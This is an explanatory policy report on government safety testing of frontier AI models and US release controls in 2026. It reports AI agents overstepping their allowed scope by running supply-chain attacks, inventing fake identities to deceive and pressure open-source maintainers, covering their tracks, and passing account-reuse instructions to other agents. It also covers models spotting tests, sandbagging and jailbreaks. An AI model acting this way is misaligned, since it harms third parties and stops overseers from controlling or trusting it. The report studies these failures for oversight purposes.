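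AISI also tests protections in this field. In October 2026, it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. Another study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can do this well, keeping such a tool private protects less than its makers suppose.

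For chatbots, AISI measures how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

The 40-fold figure depends on the testers' skill and tools as well as on the model. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique could reduce the hours of expert work needed for a bypass, even if the developer has changed nothing.

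Results on safeguards and ability need to be read together. AISI turned off the filters for both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so its success rates don't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the models. A weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones, so a minister who reads only one set of results could misjudge which model is more dangerous.

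### Autonomy and unrequested actions

Autonomy covers both what a model can do without help and what it does without being asked. AISI measures the first partly with software tasks that take a person about an hour. Models completed fewer than 5% of these in late 2023 and more than 40% two years later. AISI has also built tests of whether models could copy themselves or break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run them.

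The second is harder to measure because the tester has to wait for the model to do something wrong. By December 2025, AISI had seen only early signs of worrying abilities, all in tightly controlled experiments. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

By September 2026 AISI had clearer results from a test that put models in a simulated internet with software projects and developers. AISI gave the models a hacking task with a limited scope and counted how often they carried out supply-chain attacks on software outside that scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated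 developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs. If AISI ran the first two models equally often, it would take at least 48 runs of each to produce both percentages. With 48 runs each, there would be 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 95% intervals would be about 18 to 43% and 2 to 17%. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to luck. This is only an inference from rounded figures.

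It is less clear what the difference means. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra often checked whether it was allowed to attack before doing so, which the older models never did. An automated reply left the decision to the model, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even after reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. This could be a fault in the test, since such a reply is easy to misunderstand. But after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that list. This is more worrying than the 29.2%, because a customer who sets clear limits expects the model to keep to them.

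OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it acts more as its developers intend. Gooding found this comparison unintentionally comical in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's claim and AISI's result could both be right, because AISI tested for one known failure under conditions that encouraged it, and a model might behave better on average yet worse in that situation. Because of those conditions, the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use.

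### What the tests cannot show

No number of clean runs can show that a danger is absent. If a model behaves well in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a model that customers use a million times a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that customers use the model as the testers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The model itself may also change after the test, as the two versions of Mythos Preview illustrate.

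A model may also detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in use, or worse, because a simulated attack hurts nobody. AISI named this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra simulation, and it can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testers can make a simulation more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

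A related concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it in an exercise called an auditing game. Sandbagging would make reassuring results less reliable, but it would not cast doubt on evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network.

A government could not predict how much harm a model will cause from its abilities alone, even if it could measure them perfectly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, but its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The sceptics are right that a high score doesn't lead to disaster by itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, attackers take time to adopt new tools, and defenders use the models too. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't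 show that the tests were wrong, because they measured only one of the factors that determine how much damage attackers do.

In late 2026, AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Britain had not yet said who was responsible for the attack on its department, so nobody could use that attack to check whether AISI's scores predict real damage. Investigators would first have to find out which model the attacker used and what it contributed.

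### The tests' own hazards

The settings that give the best estimate of a model's hacking ability also make the test more dangerous. Before the evaluation that went wrong in July 2026, AISI had turned off the developers' filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The models could therefore reach the outside world without escaping from their sandbox.

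AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

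Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). It would be a mistake to calculate Wilson intervals for these rates, because the formula assumes that runs don't affect each other, and some did. One agent left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these instructions.

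AISI accepts part of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they could use the internet for, although OpenAI points out that the instructions identified the networks they were allowed to attack. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

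AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do things there that it would otherwise avoid. This is more dangerous than the problem researchers usually worry about, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy, which made a repeat much less likely. But real attackers have internet access, and a closed simulation may give a model more clues that nothing in it is real. Testers therefore have to give up some realism to keep a test safe, and they should say so when they publish the result.

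### What testing has changed

Governments often justify testing by saying it helps fix faults. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in December 2025 that the country works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Some evidence supports this, though less than one might expect after three years.

The best-documented case comes from the United States. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf, and found two new ones. At first its experts thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the faults with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites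 where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts the case as an example of how government testers helped the company find and resolve vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that state testing can improve a product, because it is specific and companies don't usually invent serious faults in their own products. But OpenAI wrote it partly to advertise the partnership, and it doesn't independently confirm that the fix worked. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing on the version already on sale, so the case supports testing after release as much as before, and it fits Narayan's claim rather badly.

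OpenAI also describes working with government testers on its safeguards against biological misuse. That work may have mattered more, but the public evidence is much less specific about which faults the testers found and what changed. The 40-fold rise in the time needed for a jailbreak is even weaker evidence, because it could have come from AISI's reports or from improvements companies made on their own.

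The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to trace a test's effect. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026, OpenAI released it in mid-November, and AISI published the alarming result on 1 December. OpenAI said that it had released the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that wider access required an extra security review. AISI had deliberately tested without those safeguards, so their presence in the product doesn't show that AISI's findings changed anything. OpenAI may have changed something in the few days between the test and the release, but neither organisation has identified any change.

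The effect on official advice is easier to see. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should patch systems within hours instead of days. Haigh admitted that none of his advice was new, and he can't make a company follow it. Still, a government can give such a warning without the developer's cooperation, and the warning helps against attackers who use some other model.

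Testers and developers could improve the evidence about fixes without helping attackers. For each serious fault, they could publish, without describing the attack method, the dates of the report and the repair and whether the testers retried the attack afterwards. Software companies already publish much of this for ordinary security flaws. Until AI companies and the institutes do the same, ministers who say that testing gets faults fixed are mostly relying on the word of the companies and their own officials.

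## Acting on the results: the United States in 2026

A government with a worrying test result can tell the developer, warn network defenders, ask for a delay, restrict who may use the model, or order the company to withdraw it. Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before because a mistake would do more harm. Reporting a fault that turns out to be harmless wastes a week for a few engineers, while withdrawing a model by mistake takes it away from every customer, including those using it to find security flaws in their own systems.

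When officials share test results with the developer or warn defenders, the company still decides whether to release the model. An order takes that decision away, but openly and under a law that a court can interpret. A request for delay is harder to classify because its effect depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The test is still voluntary if nothing happens, but if the company expects to be punished, the request works like an order without the written reasons and appeal that usually come with one.

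The American government tried most of these steps between April and July 2026. After the Treasury had warned the banks about Mythos, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to the roughly 50 already in the preview. *US to evaluate upcoming models* gives two reasons for this, national security and doubt about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason reflects the government's interest as a large customer and is unrelated to any test result.

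### The order that Trump cancelled

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials.

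The leaked draft was mild, and most of it concerned the government's own networks. A developer could choose to give the government and selected partners a 90-day window of early access to a new model, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities before its release.

Ninety days is a long time in this industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that took part could therefore lose most of its lead to a rival that didn't. The 90-day window might also have overwhelmed CAISI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had stayed in testing for the full 90 days, CAISI would have had about six models to test at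 any time, compared with about two under a 30-day window.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought an agreed process was worth having despite these drawbacks, because the government would get involved anyway. Without one, they argued, officials would ask for access through back channels on terms set case by case, and after a scare the White House would improvise under pressure. They called this "a recipe for overreach". They also conceded that a secret benchmark, combined with a say over who gets early access, would let officials pick winners.

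### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the voluntary process works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
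3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it to themselves, so a company that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days before selling to the public. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the process would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could give excellent advice on nerve agents.

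The order also provides for the milder steps. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. Officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, sometimes including covered models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

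Section 3(c) was meant to settle the argument about licensing by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described the clause as an addition to the May draft, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted it from the leaked version, so the shorter window seems to have been the main change.

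The clause creates no licensing power, but it restricts the government less than it appears to, because it does not forbid officials to use powers they already have. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that felt the government was licensing its models anyway could not sue under section 3(c). Ten days later, the government used one of those existing powers.

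### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong filters on hacking requests, and gave Mythos to a limited group with some of the filters turned off.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this their first known use against a particular frontier model. The directive told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. That wording also covered the British testers who had helped check Fable's filters before the launch.

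The government had ordered Anthropic only to restrict access to the two models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. It can't check the nationality of everyone who uses its models, and many customers build them into their own software, where the users may be employees Anthropic doesn't know about. Before officials order a company to restrict a model to certain people, they need to check that the company can identify those people.

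The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Someone had apparently got around Fable's filters by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

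Anthropic isn't neutral, but AISI's tests support part of its defence. The company argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, companies could release almost no frontier models. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

The government may still have had a reason to worry. Fable had the abilities of Mythos, so a bypass would expose more than the same trick would in a weaker model, and attackers can sometimes turn a narrow bypass into a broad one. Officials may also have known something they couldn't put in a letter. But engineers need a proper description of a fault to repair it, and a company can patch a closed model like Fable in a day. The government seems to have taken one of the most drastic steps available without making full use of the simplest, which was to give the company that description.

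Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests, apparently from the government, to take Fable off the market voluntarily. These requests presumably came before the directive, since Fable was already off the market afterwards.

In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard no other company could prepare for. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Fable returned with new safeguards that pass more requests to weaker models. The change could mean that the government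 had found a real weakness, or only that Anthropic had made the product worse to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale is a good idea because, if it had existed in June, both sides could have argued about a severity score. The promise of early access seems less like a free choice, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove points out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

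### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced to customers as "bad news". When OpenAI agreed to wait, government controls were still keeping Fable, the best public model from OpenAI's main rival, off the market.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request for customer-by-customer approval of access. OpenAI's statement, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI asked officials to approve each customer or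 only told them who the customers were.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the planned date. OpenAI had complained in June about releasing models in stages, and said that companies and the government were working without the standards Trump's order had called for.

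A White House official disputed the whole description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". By the official's account, the tests and meetings were voluntary.

Neither CAISI nor OpenAI explained what CAISI found during the 13-day delay. The delay may have been well worth it if CAISI found a fault and OpenAI fixed it, but if CAISI found nothing, customers waited two weeks and officials gained some reassurance. Without knowing which happened, it is difficult to defend the delay as a scientific exercise, even for someone inclined to believe it was one.

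### The unpublished framework

Both episodes happened before the process in the executive order existed. Agencies had until 1 August to design it. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it, and that companies that weren't invited did not know what was in it.

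Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed and talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework has these features:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither of these terms has a clear definition.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
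- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open-weight models after their release.

The definition is less precise than the June order, which tied a model's status to a measured threshold of hacking ability, although the threshold was secret. "National security risks" could cover almost anything a capable model does. The classified benchmark may make the definition more precise, but a company that hasn't seen the benchmark can't know.

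Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. Each day of review then costs a company more, because its model is finished and waiting to be sold. If testers find a fault at that stage, the company will probably have to either delay the release or release the model with the fault.

Smaller developers, by contrast, complain that they don't know how capable a model has to be before the framework covers it, and that they may find out only when the model is nearly finished. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework and so be able to release without a review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics also worry that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start.

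The secrecy began before the framework. In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The ban can't have been complete, since CAISI and AISI's joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 later became public.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This question had practical importance because the White House had asked companies in September to hold models back from AISI.

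The government has published detailed guidance on containing runaway AI agents, but not on how it will judge a developer's next model. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. CAISI took part under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include blocking and shutting down agents quickly and restarting work only when leadership is satisfied.

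Since September the administration has relied more on companies to check themselves. Trump signed a voluntary accord that month with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the accord was still voluntary and that Trump encouraged "self-policing".

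None of these later accounts names a third model that the government held back. The administration may have become more relaxed, or companies may now agree on a release date with officials before announcing it, in which case outsiders would see no delay. Congress may find out more. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

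### Is it licensing?

The White House is right that no statute requires a developer to get permission to release a model, and OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But a week before a White House official said that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", that was not true of Fable. A government order had stopped Anthropic from selling the model, though the company wanted to continue.

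Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, he wrote that the order really established involuntary licensing and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him correct. He describes the outcome accurately, but his account of the cause is less convincing, because the government didn't need the June order to do any of this. The export-control power was older, and the testing agreements with CAISI date from 2024 and May 2026.

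The sequence fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning better. They predicted that a White House without a settled process would improvise and overreach, and it did so 17 days after they published. The August framework only partly addresses their concern, because they wanted rules that people could contest, and people can't contest these rules without having read them.

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes drug-style approval but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. The Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies can dispute its reasons, whereas Anthropic got its models back through private talks. The comparison is persuasive, but Londoño is wrong to conclude that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken the tests and, if Politico is right, refused a later request to withdraw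 the model. This is more discouraging for other developers, because cooperating with the testers did not protect Anthropic. Londoño also writes that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that Fable was safe, but the company's statement of 12 June mentions only the testing.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches nearly the same conclusion. It argues that the president now sets the standards for frontier models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them, and that together these powers are "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its claim that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a reasonable one given the dates. Conner wrote both this article and the October one in Lawfare, so they aren't independent judgements.

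The article also calls the June directive a stark contradiction of section 3(c). This is legally doubtful, since the clause limits only what section 3 itself authorises. But the political criticism is fair, because almost everyone had read the clause as a promise that companies would decide for themselves when to release their models.

The NYU Stern Center made the opposite complaint in a June article for Just Security. It saw the lack of a mandatory review as the order's main flaw, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or no longer willing to cooperate. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley and the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said much the same on the day of the signing. The export controls partly weakened this argument by showing that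 the government could bind an American developer. There is still a case for a mandatory review, because the government couldn't target the export controls precisely, and under a mandatory review both sides would at least have known beforehand what the test was.

The companies are less hostile to regulation than one might expect. In its statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process in statute. Amodei went further on 30 November and asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. He also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, without a government request. OpenAI's complaint in June was also about the lack of standards. Large companies may prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Still, the developers,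 a libertarian institute and a progressive one all object to the lack of known criteria, so that objection deserves more weight than the dispute over the word "licensing".

### Telling a test from a gate

A voluntary testing programme can stop being voluntary without a new law or an announcement, so the official who runs it may not notice. These are the signs to look for, with the American evidence for each.

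| Sign | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release waits for consent | Not at launch, but the return did | Yes, in practice, for 13 days | Review of up to 30 days; no formal consent |
| Refusal brings a penalty | Apparently yes | Unknown, as OpenAI agreed | Unknown |
| Criteria are secret or missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials choose the customers | Yes, in late June | Disputed | Partly, through trusted partners |
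| No written reasons or appeal | No detailed reasons; private talks | Private talks | None made public |
| Tester and enforcer share a boss | Yes, at Commerce | Yes, at Commerce | Several agencies, none in charge |

A delay is weak evidence by itself, because companies postpone launches for many reasons. Anthropic, for example, itself chose to hold back Mythos Preview in April. The evidence is stronger if the company had a launch date, moved it because officials asked, and set a new one only after the officials had finished. Altman's post and the timing of the July announcement fit that pattern closely. Officials can check for it by recording the developer's planned launch date before the tests begin.

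How the government treats a company that refuses is the best evidence, and the United States offers one apparent case. According to Politico, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable, and Commerce then made it impossible to sell. This doesn't prove retaliation, because the directive may have had a separate justification. Even without proof, other developers will wait two weeks if they think retaliation is likely enough that they would rather not risk it. The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic, still in the courts, can only have strengthened that impression. An example of a developer that turned down a request, released its model and suffered no consequences would support the White House's account better than denials do.

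Testers have to keep some of their questions secret, because developers could train on them and criminals could learn from them. Examination boards also hide their questions, but they publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could likewise keep its hacking tasks classified and publish what kind of ability makes a model covered, how long the review takes and who decides. It has published some of this in the order, but has withheld the framework that would make the rest usable. In June, Ball thought that the administration didn't know what would satisfy it. If he was right, there was no criterion to keep secret, and the decision depended on which officials were involved.

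A government's say over who can use a model is easy to overlook because it looks like a security measure. Giving power companies and hospitals early access is a sensible use of a test result, but it becomes a restriction when everyone else has to wait for officials to approve them. In late June, only organisations that the government had approved had access to Mythos, and all the companies among them were American.

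Written reasons matter because they show whether the test result led to the decision. In Fable's case, outsiders can't connect the directive to any government test. Londoño reports that the claims about the jailbreak came from another private entity, and the government described no expert evaluation of its own. State testing did not prevent the ban, and the American government may therefore have imposed it without relying on such testing at all. That would complicate the usual account that testing turned into permission.

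With GPT-5.6 the link is much closer. CAISI, which did the testing, is part of the Commerce Department. The department had issued the directive against Anthropic two weeks earlier and had not yet lifted it. A developer answering CAISI's questions knew that the same department could take its product off the market. Volunteering a fault that the testers hadn't found would then be unwise, but voluntary testing depends on developers doing so.

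## Putting state testing into law

A statute could fix some faults of the American arrangement by setting out in advance which models officials may hold back, for how long and on what evidence. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Several members had made proposals, which differ on nearly every choice a drafter faces.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory tests. On the day Trump signed his June order, Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, under which the NSA would review powerful models before release. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the bill's main terms.

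The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on private checkers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a dangerous system. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) summarises a six-point framework, without legislative text, that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published in October.

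| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Models above 10^26 training operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Systems above a training cost and a revenue threshold | Frontier models, including open ones |
| State test before release | Compulsory | None | None | "Continuous" testing, timing open |
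| Who tests | NSA | Private verifiers with a government licence | Nobody | Government and third parties |
| Time limit | 30 days, plus 30 | None, as release doesn't wait | None | Open |
| Who can stop a model | NSA, in effect | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Open |
| Status | In committee | In committee, rewrite under way | In committee | No bill |

The three bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any law will still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Politico has reported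 that Trahan may go ahead with a rewritten version without Obernolte, which would make the bill stronger and probably harder to enact.

### Which models and which companies

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A company knows roughly how much computation it has used, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply.

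Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why the computing threshold is a poor guide to danger. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used the same threshold. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which did better than its rivals largely because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at writing code and almost certainly fell below the threshold. The total computing used in training is also harder to calculate than it looks. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computing used when one model writes training text for another, or when a training run fails and restarts. Companies could exploit the unclear cases to stay just under the threshold.

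They expected their alternative, a threshold based on a company's spending, to cover five to ten American firms. Spending is easier to audit than training operations, and a company would stay covered even if it changed its techniques. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a larger model's answers.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two methods. Once a developer has trained a model above the compute threshold, its duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. This spares universities and start-ups the heaviest duties. But the safety plan that a large developer must publish has to cover only its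 models above 10^26 operations, so it could leave out a future model like o1-mini. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so unless the law treats successive models as one system, it would not cover most models until better ones had replaced them.

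If a law aimed at companies requires tests, it still needs a way to choose which models to test. It could use spending to determine which companies must tell the government about every new model, then use a short test of ability to determine which of those models get a full review. Trump's order already includes the second step, in the form of a classified benchmark.

Drafters also have to specify when a changed model needs a new test. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, and the Act leaves the criteria to later rules. Its examples are more helpful. One is publishing a model's parameters, so a company that had sold a closed model safely for a year would have to report on it again before publishing its parameters.

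### Who tests and who sets the standard

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows how real attackers work. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill would entitle the agency to information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, much of which companies now share only if they choose. It would also have the NSA examine chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The agency specialises in communications and computer networks, so it would need to borrow biologists from elsewhere for this work.

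Cantwell would divide the work by subject. NIST would write the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private tester might be good at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. This division fits what private evaluators already do well, but a developer could face several testers at once, and somebody would have to combine their findings into one answer. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress proposed a dedicated Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. That would have made it clearer who was responsible for the overall answer, but the office would have had to recruit its experts from scratch.

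The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Under the June order, the director of the NSA helps set the benchmark and also decides which models meet it, and no outsider has the access needed to notice if the benchmark is faulty. The research centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

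This would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a task that a model can solve by a shortcut, but it would do less about political pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre would find it awkward to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark was worthless. Having the assessors report to Congress as well would help.

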